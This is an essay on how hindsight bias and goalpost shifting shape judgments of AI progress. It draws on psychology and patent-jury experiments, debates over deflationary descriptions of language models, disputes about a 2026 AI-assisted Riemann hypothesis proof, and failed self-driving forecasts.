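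Several experiments test how the ease of producing an explanation affects people's judgments, separately from the explanation's content. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes one that used the British-Gurkha war from Fischhoff's 1975 study. Participants who had to give two thoughts about a different ending came to see that ending as more likely. Those who had to give ten saw it as less likely, although they had thought about it more. Ten thoughts are hard to come up with, and participants apparently took the difficulty as evidence against the ending. In related experiments, the effect vanished when researchers encouraged participants to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting.

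People also struggle to imagine not knowing something they know. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* describes an experiment where people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and predicted that listeners would recognize half of them, but the listeners recognized only 3%. The tappers knew which tune they were tapping, so the rhythm seemed enough to identify it. Similarly, someone who knows what language models can do today may think those abilities were obvious from the research papers of 2020.

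### Why explained surprises look obvious

In 1977 Fischhoff and Paul Slovic tested hindsight bias on the results of scientific experiments. Participants read how researchers had set up a study. Some then learned the result, while others considered the same result as a possibility. Those who knew it was real found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the study was more likely to produce it. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked people to explain how the study could have come out the other way, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

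Chen and colleagues successfully replicated this experiment in 2021 with 608 participants, finding an average d of 0.40, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications. That is almost exactly the average from the larger of the two meta-analyses. The task resembles reading an AI paper, where the method and the score usually appear together, so the reader doesn't have to guess one from the other.

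Adding an explanation can strengthen the effect. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Wong in which participants read summaries of 12 studies of teaching methods. Each summary gave either the real result or its opposite, with or without an explanation. Results seemed more obvious with an explanation, even though some of the explained results were false. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a result was predictable, because people can often explain the opposite result too.

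Munnich and colleagues' own experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, are a reason for caution. They compared people who did not know a study's result, people who knew it, and people who also read an explanation of it. They found little hindsight bias and little extra effect of the explanation. Among the students, those who read an explanation were on average slightly more surprised than those who did not know the result. The researchers suspect they accidentally removed the bias by asking everyone to explain a different result before giving any ratings. The group that did not know the real result also had to explain how it could have come about, so everyone had made some sense of it, which may have left little difference to find.

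Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, defence, or making sense*, proposed that surprise can protect people from hindsight bias, but only when they fail to explain the result. An expected result produces little bias because people make little effort to explain it. An unexpected one makes them search for an explanation, and if they find one, the bias is usually larger. If they don't, they stay surprised, and the bias may shrink or even reverse. Four experiments supported this model. It also fits Foster and Keane's view, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, that surprise is a sense of how hard an event is to explain.

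If Pezzo is right, language models' results are especially likely to seem obvious in hindsight. The results have often been startling, but almost anyone can repeat a one-sentence explanation of how developers train the models. An equally startling result with no simple explanation should stay surprising for longer.

### Mandel's patent experiments

American patent law denies a patent to any invention that someone with ordinary skill in the field would have found obvious when the inventor applied. The judges and juries who decide this nearly always know what the invention is.

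Gregory Mandel, a law professor, tested how much knowing an invention affects whether people judge it obvious. His mock jurors read about a practical problem and the products that already existed, in scenarios based on real patent disputes. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual lessons, and the inventor's solution was a ball marked with finger positions. Another was how to make a fishing lure taste salty, and the solution was to mix salt into the plastic. Some participants weren't told the solution and had to judge whether one would have been obvious. Others read the same text plus a sentence revealing the invention.

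| Invention | Called it obvious without knowing the invention | Called it obvious knowing the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Marked baseball (two studies combined) | 34% | 71% |
| Salted fishing lure | 23% | 54% |

Mandel estimated that the extra sentence changed the verdicts of about half the mock jurors in the baseball case and about a third in the lure case. The table implies a smaller effect than Mandel estimated for the baseball, since the share of jurors who called it obvious rose by 37 points. For the lure, the share rose by 31 points, which is close to Mandel's estimate.

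271 Patent Blog's *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006) describes a later study that tested the effect of a hint. When nothing in earlier publications suggested combining existing ideas, 42% of jurors who did not know the solution called it obvious, compared with 71% of those who did. When the publications explicitly suggested the combination, the figures were 49% and 85%. The hint therefore raised the share by 7 points among jurors who did not know the solution and by 14 points among those who did. The difference between those increases may be chance, but it is what one would expect if a clue looks more important once people know what it led to. OpenAI's scaling paper of January 2020 may look more important to readers now for the same reason.

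Mandel found in *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006) that jury instructions describing hindsight bias and warning against it did not reduce its effect. According to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), people who knew the invention and called it obvious were more confident than those who judged without knowing it. In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel found no sign that the courts' own tests for obviousness solved the problem. He recommended splitting the decision so that someone could judge obviousness before learning about the invention.

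Warnings have failed in other settings too. Participants in Fischhoff's 1976 study did no better after he told them about the bias and how to avoid it. Kamin and Rachlinski, in *Determining Liability in Hindsight*, asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of those who knew the flood had happened called the city negligent. A procedure meant to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

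One exception suggests that timing matters. JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* describes research by Conklin (2022) in which a prompt given to jurors before they heard the evidence significantly reduced hindsight bias. By the time a later warning arrives, people may already have explained the outcome to themselves. But this single study does not establish that timing made the difference.

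Asking people for specific alternatives has worked better than warning them about hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs cite an experiment in which physicians who knew the correct diagnosis showed less bias after giving a reason for each competing diagnosis. They recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives, since struggling to find more could make the real outcome look even more certain. For a language model's exam result, that might mean explaining how the model could have failed and what reason people would now call obvious.

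Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, dispute Mandel's interpretation. They give somewhat different percentages for his first study (24% and 76% for the baseball, 23% and 59% for the lure), but they mainly object to its design. Jurors who did not know the invention had to judge whether *a* solution was obvious, which includes whether one exists, while jurors who knew it judged whether that particular solution was obvious. The scenarios were also only about a page long, so jurors may reasonably have treated the invention as information about how hard the problem was. And a difference between the two groups is not necessarily a bias, because nobody knows what share of jurors should have called either invention obvious.

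These objections are fair, and they make the percentages an uncertain measure of bias. The question also changes outside the laboratory. In 2019, a forecaster had to judge whether any method would get a computer through a bar exam, which one, and how soon. Today people can look at one method that worked and ask whether it makes sense. This is much easier to answer, and answering it does not settle the question the forecaster faced.

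### Five descriptions that came before the abilities

A deflationary description is an account of an AI system's simple working parts, meant to show that its performance is unremarkable. Common examples are "next-word prediction", "autocomplete", "stochastic parrot", "pattern matching" and "just search". All of these descriptions existed before some of the abilities they now make look obvious.

OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 as a model with a simple objective, to "predict the next word, given all of the previous words within some text". The AI researchers who answered the 2022 survey almost certainly knew this. Yet they expected it to take years for AI to write essays and answer open-ended questions, only months before ChatGPT could do both.

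In July 2020, James Vincent of The Verge called GPT-3 "merely an autocomplete program" in *OpenAI's latest breakthrough is astonishingly powerful, but still fighting its flaws*, but added that the invention could define the coming decade. That October, Yann LeCun, who understood the technology at least as well, judged GPT-3 far less useful than Vincent had. People who agreed about how the model worked could therefore disagree about how much it mattered. The comparison to autocomplete was still in use in 2026, when McBurnett hoped in *After the heroes* that the Riemann proof would persuade doubters that AI is not "just autocompleting like a spell check".

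Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) for a system that strings together pieces of language "without any reference to meaning". They were writing about the cost and potential harm of ever-larger models, and did not forecast that such models would soon do competition mathematics. The Hypermind forecasters did not foresee this five months later either, and their prediction for the MATH benchmark was far too low.

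In March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull contrasted the human mind with "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They argued that such systems could not explain the world or reason morally. They made no prediction about an olympiad gold medal, which language models won 28 months later.

The equivalent description of game-playing programs is "just search." Schaeffer, his co-authors and Levy all knew how such programs searched, but none of them predicted AlphaGo's victory in 2016. The description was partly right, because AlphaGo did use search, but it left out the neural networks that made the victory possible.

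This shows that knowing the descriptions was not enough to predict the abilities, though the descriptions may still be true. They could not have been enough, because they fit models with and without the abilities equally well and so cannot explain the difference. For example, the small versions of GPT-3 that failed at three-digit addition were next-word predictors, and so was the full version, which usually succeeded.

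### What the descriptions are good for

People who use these descriptions can reply that they offered them as true statements about how the models work, not as forecasts. A language model does produce text one piece at a time, and developers train it mainly by having it predict text. When a company presents such a system as a digital colleague, a plain account of how it works is a useful correction.

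They can also say that the descriptions protect people from reading too much into a chatbot's answers. Bender and colleagues argued that readers automatically look for a person's intentions behind fluent writing, and so find meaning that the system did not put there. Someone who remembers that a chatbot is predicting text is less likely to mistake a confident answer for knowledge or a sympathetic one for concern. On this view, the impressed user, not the skeptic, is claiming more than is known.

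Their best argument is that the descriptions predict real failures. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. They tested this by having GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Someone who thought GPT-4 had learned the cipher's rule and was applying it would not have expected such a gap.

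This is a strong defense of using the descriptions to look for weaknesses, but not of using them to explain away successes. "It only predicts text, so check its references" is good advice. "It only predicts text, so of course it passed the bar exam" is poor reasoning, because before the exam people often cited the same fact as a reason to expect the model to fail. In Fischhoff's 1974 example, the prison inmate's good record could similarly be used to explain why he came back or why he didn't.

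### Why the training objective does not settle the abilities

The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) give a more general reply in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They call it a "redescription fallacy" to conclude that a system cannot have some ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers hitting strings, and a brain can think even though it is a collection of firing neurons. To show that next-word prediction rules out an ability, a critic needs evidence that no next-word predictor could have it.

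The reply rests on a distinction between what training rewards and what a system learns to do to earn the reward. Natural selection favored whatever helped human ancestors leave descendants, but no one could infer from that alone that people can do calculus. Likewise, predicting the next word of a detective story may require only knowing common phrases, or it may require working out who committed the crime. The training objective is the same in both cases, so only tests of the trained model or studies of its internal workings can show which it has learned to do.

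In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read which squares each player held from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model had learned to track the state of the game because doing so helped it predict moves. This shows that "it only predicts the next move" can be true of a system that also keeps track of the board. Othello is far simpler than the world, so the result does not show that models trained on ordinary text understand what they write about.

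According to the philosophical reply, a model's training objective does not rule out an ability. Enthusiasts sometimes miss that the objective does not guarantee one either. Agreeing on how developers trained a model does not settle whether it reasons, understands or merely imitates.

### A test for deflationary descriptions

We can test whether a description of a language model helps predict its abilities by asking someone who uses it, "If this is all the system does, what will the next model be unable to do?" They should name a task and a date before anyone has tried the model.

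McCoy and colleagues' account does well on this test. They identified a weakness that others could check, and it persisted after GPT-4. In 2024 they found that OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in reasoning, performed much better overall but still did worse when the correct answer was unlikely text.

To their credit, Chomsky and his co-authors also gave an example that could be checked. They wrote that such programs might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT and reported that it gave the correct meaning. This is some evidence that "pattern matching" is a poor guide to what these systems will get wrong, although the prediction was hedged and one sentence does not refute a theory of language.

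Many people who use these descriptions would say that no particular task is beyond a language model, because their point is about understanding or consciousness. That position is respectable, but someone who holds it can't also claim that the description makes a model's performance unsurprising, since it would have fit a much weaker performance equally well. Others may name a task and then redefine reasoning after a model does it.

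The test also applies to favorable descriptions. "It just needs more scale" was a better guide to the progress of the early 2020s than "stochastic parrot", but it can also be used to explain any success after the fact. Anyone who relies on it should also be able to name something the next model will still fail to do.

### The Riemann proof as a prediction

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an unusual case because almost nobody can explain it. A computer has checked the proof, but McBurnett notes that no human has read through its 17 million lines of code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

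If Pezzo's model is right, mathematicians should go on finding the proof surprising until a readable account exists. Those who understand the account should then begin to see the result as having been within reach all along. Nobody has tested this prediction yet.

There may not be much time to do so. By November 30, ten days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had directed AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had produced a 73-page account that lists the steps still accepted without verification. Researchers could give one of these accounts to half of a group of number theorists, then ask everyone how likely such a proof had seemed in the summer of 2026. The theory implies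 that those who had read and understood the account would give higher estimates.

The prediction is less clear for everyone else. A person who has never studied prime numbers can feel that the matter makes sense without a 45-page outline. They may be satisfied with "the computer tried an enormous number of possibilities", even if that poorly describes what Alpöge and Claude did, and their surprise could fade long before any mathematician's.

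## Why the standard for success changes after a machine meets it

People can stop being surprised by an advance without misremembering what they expected, if they decide that what the machine did is less important than they had thought. Goalpost shifting means replacing a standard for success with a harder or different one after a machine has met it.

### How goalpost shifting differs from hindsight bias

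Suppose the lawyer who gave a program a 10% chance of passing a bar exam also believed that a pass would show legal reasoning. After a program passes, the lawyer remembers having said 50%, because of hindsight bias. Goalpost shifting changes what the pass means to the lawyer, who now says that the exam only ever tested memory and that real legal reasoning is advising a client.

| | Still thinks a pass shows legal reasoning | Now thinks a pass shows only memory |
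|---|---|---|
| Remembers saying 10% | "I was badly wrong about something important." | "I was wrong, but about something that matters less than I thought." |
| Remembers saying 50% | "This is important, and I half expected it." | "I half expected it, and it doesn't matter." |

In the bottom right corner, nothing is left to surprise the lawyer. An old forecast, if one exists, can correct the number, but it can correct the standard only if the lawyer also wrote down what a pass would show.

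Showing that someone has shifted the goalposts requires that person's own earlier standard, which accusers seldom produce. After AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, a mathematics professor asked in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* whether AI would replace professional mathematicians, and answered, "I’m still waiting for the proof." In November 2026 other critics objected that a research-level proof was not enough because nobody understood it. These objections came from different people, so the apparent move from contests to research to understanding doesn't show that anyone changed their standard. Each advance satisfies some critics and leaves those with stricter standards still objecting, which can make a field seem to shift its goalposts even when none of its members has.

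### Solved problems that stopped counting as AI

The computer scientist Larry Tesler said around 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Douglas Hofstadter made the remark famous in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, with "AI" in place of "intelligence". Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, critics replied that it wasn't thinking.

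One version of Tesler's remark is about the label "AI", which people may stop applying to a technique simply because it has become ordinary software, even if their idea of intelligence hasn't changed. Tesler's own version is about what people count as intelligence. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its intelligence, so for them anything a machine can do must not be intelligence.

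Chess is the clearest case with a dated record. In 1950 Claude Shannon wrote that a good chess program would force people either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their concept of thinking. Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and not just play chess. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He had narrowed his concept of thinking, the second of Shannon's two options.

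The Turing test is a less clear case. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine able to pass for a person in typed conversation should count as thinking. He predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling machine from human after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a test in which participants chatted with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then judged which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5, playing a human character, 73% of the time. Few researchers concluded that it could think. But the philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that a machine could pass such a test without understanding anything, and someone who already agreed with him could deny that GPT-4.5 thinks without changing their standard.

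### Santoro and Monin's experiments

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested an idea close to Tesler's explanation. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they got it from watching people discuss AlphaGo. People seemed defensive and increasingly talked about what AI still couldn't do.

Santoro and Monin first listed 20 human traits and asked 200 people to rate humans' and AI's capacity for each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20. The gap was small for ten "shared" traits, such as using logic and language, and large for ten "distinctive" ones, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love.

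In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings. Further experiments tested other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted to find, and the effect kept appearing. In the last one, just mentioning AI advances was enough to produce it. The five studies had 5,111 participants in all.

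The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the traits that AI shares, but they did not. "They didn’t say logic is less central to human nature," Santoro told Simmons. This is a problem for anyone who cites the work as proof of goalpost shifting, because participants kept the standard that machines had met and gave more weight to other traits.

The ratings were also about being human, not about intelligence or achievement. The experiments compared separate groups, so no participant stated a standard, watched a machine meet it and then changed it. Nobody made or recalled a forecast, so the results are not evidence for or against hindsight bias. They do suggest a motive for goalpost shifting, since news of AI's progress seems to make people value whatever AI appears to lack. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI effect", but other writers use that name for Tesler's observation, so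 it is easy to cite one as evidence for the other.

The experiments also predate ChatGPT, as Santoro and Monin note in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Their list of distinctive traits included a sense of humor and a personality, which many chatbot users might no longer include. The researchers wonder whether people will keep finding new distinctions or get used to having fewer.

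### When a standard deserves to change

Some revisions of the standard are justified. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a Second Thoughts essay written after GPT-4 came out, argues that people discover the full extent of certain problems only as they solve parts of them. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would need to master thinking to play chess, because the only chess players they knew were people. Programs then played well by searching through moves. Nobody could have been sure beforehand that this would work, so the flaw in the test became clear only after a program succeeded. The essay treats GPT-4's result on a college-level biology exam in the same way. Five years earlier, almost anyone would have said that acing the exam took substantial reasoning. After GPT-4's result, it seemed that shallow reasoning and enormous knowledge were enough.

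That last step is disputable. When a machine passes a test, the test may be easier than people thought or the machine may be better than they thought, and the pass is evidence for both.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that an exam requires general reasoning, and gives a machine a 5% chance of having it. A machine with general reasoning will certainly pass. If the exam does have a shortcut, a machine without general reasoning has a 50% chance of passing. Treating the two questions as independent, the chance of a pass is

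0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.0975,

or just under 10%. After a pass, the chance that the machine has general reasoning rises from 5% to about 51% (0.05 / 0.0975). The chance that the exam has a shortcut rises from 10% to about 54%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because both things can be true.

A person in this position should change their mind about the machine as well as the exam, rather than deciding that the exam was easy and keeping their 5% estimate for the machine. They may have good reason to revise the standard, but they shouldn't deny having been surprised, since a pass had less than a 10% chance beforehand under either explanation.

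Later evidence can help show whether a machine passed a test through general ability or a shortcut. Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that it had used a shortcut. Language models passed exams in many subjects, which looks like evidence of general ability. Second Thoughts argues that these tasks were all of one kind, since a qualified person could do each in a few minutes without background information. It compares the models to a tennis player whose four tournament wins don't suggest he could win the Tour de France. The essay also listed abilities it thought were still missing, such as doing long, creative work with many rounds of revision. Anyone who accepted that argument in 2023 has to take the Riemann proof seriously, because Alpöge and Claude worked on it for months, although Alpöge directed much of the work.

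The same argument came up within days of the proof. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes a suggestion that a problem solved sooner than expected may simply have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, granted this and replied that finding far more efficient AI algorithms might then be "easier than expected" too.

### The dispute over the Riemann proof

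AI's Riemann proof came years before most forecasters expected it, and a computer has checked every step. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede nevertheless deny that it is the achievement it seems to be. They start from the idea that a proof is special because it gives a mathematician a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle the mathematician can go through it alone. For that, people must be able to understand the proof and share it. For most of history, they also had to grasp the main ideas behind a theorem in order to prove it, and those ideas then contributed to further work.

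Human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation of why mathematicians can trust them is that someone could, in principle, turn them into complete formal proofs that a machine can check. De Toffoli and Duede concede that many people regard complete formal proofs as the gold standard, but they answer that the flood of AI-generated ones may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof.

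Defenders of the result can reply that mathematicians had already accepted machine checking as the strictest test of correctness. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, is a good precedent. Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof in 1998. Riehl reports in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that four years later, twelve referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. A leading journal published it in 2005 anyway, and a formal version later removed the doubt. Six weeks before the Riemann announcement, Hales (2026) wrote in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters to him in mathematics is its consistency and reliability.

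On November 12, eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had already set out a checklist for AI-generated Lean proofs in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Its four questions are whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The first question is less trivial than it sounds. Buzzard gives the example of a plausible formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it does not exclude zero.

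The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favor the day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it. None of the questions is about whether anyone understands the argument, because Buzzard was explaining when to believe a theorem. Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, and the communities wrote that they look forward to work explaining the new ideas.

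The wish for understanding is older than the Riemann proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who died in 2012: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." By March 2025, the philosopher Weatherall and the mathematician Wolfson had argued in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as knowledge. Their February 2026 version adds that even a perfectly sound AI proof would have value only through the thinking it stimulates among mathematicians.

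*Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) says that proofs traditionally had to be fully comprehensible, but that mathematicians had already begun to accept results whose proofs were not. In a summer lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) asked what should happen if an AI tool produced a long, verified proof that nobody understood. The Leiden Declaration, which researchers drew up in June 2026, names "certainty and understanding" as the two purposes of proof, according to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026).

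So the critics did not invent the value they appeal to. But most of these earlier statements treat understanding as a purpose of proof, or as what makes a proof worth having, rather than as a requirement for something to count as a proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, a September 2026 essay, quotes a writer who worried that mathematicians might come to know that great theorems were "true (proven!)" without understanding why. He thought they would then have to rethink what mathematics is, but he was still willing to call such theorems proven.

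The definition is therefore newer than the value, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge when they write of articulating "a new ideal". Their publisher's introduction calls the result "a radical new definition". The best argument in their favor, which also works for chess, is that while only people could prove hard theorems, a proof nearly always brought understanding, so nobody had to say which of the two they wanted. Collas (2026) argues that AI didn't create this confusion but exposed it by making proofs easy to produce while understanding stayed scarce.

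Calling the result an "empty triumph" still goes too far, because the proof settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. On the day of the announcement, Aaronson (2026) bet in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would stand, but added that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Alpöge agrees that the work is unfinished. He wrote that he had "just taken a step" and intended to understand the argument and explain it to others.

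### A second dispute, over what the proof means for AI

Some people had said in advance that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a sign of something larger. Häggström quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that if an AI could prove it, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that people had named it as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI more often than any other single challenge. He adds that after earlier results, people could still ask whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it.

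In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about AI, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compares it to Deep Blue, a special-purpose success that did not carry over to much else. He points out that the work relied on Lean and its huge mathematical library, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. He also cites his 2024 prediction that methods based on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields.

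That prediction has a date, so Marcus did not make up the distinction after the fact. But Häggström recalls that in 2024 Marcus also rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus's post on the proof doesn't mention this. The rebuke may have been fair given the models of the time, but a reader who sees only the successful prediction will think the proof surprised Marcus less than it probably did.

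Sutherland's remark about "an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis" has a different weakness as a standard, because people can disagree in good faith about whether an AI working with an expert qualifies. Anyone who wants a threshold to hold after someone crosses it has to settle such details beforehand, as people who set capability red lines try to do.

### Telling an honest revision from an evasive one

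The best sign that people have revised a standard honestly is that someone proposed the new standard before a machine met the old one. Searle's objection to the Turing test easily meets this condition. Thurston's remark shows that the view that the purpose of mathematics is understanding meets it too, but the remark is weaker evidence that people already thought a proof nobody understands isn't a proof.

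Someone who revises a standard honestly also admits to having held the old one. Hofstadter did this with chess, so his listeners could tell that he had been wrong. Someone who says "Chess was never a test of intelligence" reaches the same conclusion but hides the earlier mistake, which was a reason to be more careful about the next test.

People should also have a reason to reject the old standard beyond the fact that a machine met it. With Deep Blue they had one, because they could see that the program was useless at everything except chess. The complaint that the Riemann proof is unreadable has some support too, but part of it may reflect what readers are used to. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* found that AI-generated proofs tend to rebuild results from foundations where a person would cite a known theorem, and suggests that mathematicians can learn to expect this.

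A fair standard applies to people as well as machines. If a critic accepted the Kepler proof in 2005, when the referees could not check all of it, but rejects the Riemann proof because nobody has read it, the critic needs to explain the difference. They could do so by pointing out that the Kepler proof came with a 339-page paper that set out its strategy.

Finally, the person should say what would satisfy the new standard. This is difficult when the standard is understanding. According to Boston Review, no two of the philosophers who have recently tried to define mathematical understanding agree on what it is. A critic can still name something concrete, such as a complete account that number theorists can follow and teach.

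The proof could meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard fairly soon, if number theorists end up with an account they can follow and teach. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an exposition that reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms and leaves all thirteen to be proved. Progress has been uneven, however. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reported that the shortened code stayed at about 480,000 lines through more than 2,000 further edits, though others got it lower within days. A critic who accepted De Toffoli and Duede's standard and then asked for a proof that a human had found unaided would be changing the standard after the machine had met it.

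## Why failed predictions such as self-driving timelines also look obvious

Hindsight can also make a failed prediction look bound to fail, because a missed deadline is an outcome too. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had predicted for years that its cars would soon drive themselves. In July 2021 he wrote on Twitter that he "didn't expect it to be so hard, but the difficulty is obvious in retrospect".

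The experimental evidence for hindsight bias is weaker for failures than for successes. In the Nixon study, students' memories of their predictions shifted reliably for events they believed had happened, but not for events they believed had not. Perhaps people have little to explain when nothing happens. Failed technology forecasts, however, often involve events such as a fatal crash or the closure of a company, which encourage people to explain why the failure was bound to happen.

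### The forecasts of 2012 to 2019

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. More forecasts followed, many of them about robotaxis (self-driving taxis).

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Situation at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | September 2012 | September 2017 | Volunteers in Phoenix could ride with an employee at the wheel |
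| Ford: cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service | August 2016 | 2021 | None in service |
| John Zimmer of Lyft: self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | September 2016 | 2021 | Lyft had sold its self-driving unit |
| Musk: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | No such trip |
| General Motors: a driverless taxi service in large cities | November 2017 | 2019 | Postponed |
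| Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | 2020 | None |

How far off Brin's forecast was depends on what he meant by "experience". Waymo, as Google's project is now called, opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By that standard, his forecast was three years too early. Zimmer's was much further off, because it was about most of a national company's business.

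People who weren't selling cars predicted later dates. Researchers who answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave a median date of 2027 for AI driving a truck better than a person, which has not arrived yet.

Investors took the optimism seriously. The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion in self-driving investments and deals between August 2014 and June 2017. In August 2018, Morgan Stanley analysts valued Waymo at $175 billion, four months before it launched a paid service for the public. Spending on that scale is better evidence of belief than a speech. It doesn't prove investors were confident, though, since a carmaker that saw only a 20% chance of success might have invested to avoid being left behind.

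Several self-driving projects then suffered setbacks. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. A year later, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

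### What the skeptics predicted

Some experts had publicly disagreed with the companies. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, told a US Senate committee in March 2016 that self-driving cars were not ready for widespread use. The transportation researcher Steven Shladover wrote in *Scientific American* in June that cars that could drive themselves in every situation would not arrive until about 2075.

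The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has graded them every year since. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2032 that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even in only part of the city.

These warnings show that informed people could doubt the companies' schedules at the time. But other informed people were investing billions, so the warnings do not show that everyone could see through the schedules. Saying "I never believed it" now is a claim of foresight, and it needs the same four-part test as a claim to have foreseen ChatGPT. Brooks does well on this test because his prediction has a date, fairly clear terms and a list of other predictions made alongside it.

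### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 American cities at the end of October, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Most of its cars are in a few of those cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

Waymo's ridership grew fast until this spring. Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that the company gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. It passed 250,000 in April 2025 and announced 500,000 in late March 2026. Since then its public figure has hardly changed. The forecasting service FutureSearch notes that a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" on November 17. From the growth in mileage and fleet size, however, FutureSearch estimates that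 the true number was between 550,000 and 700,000.

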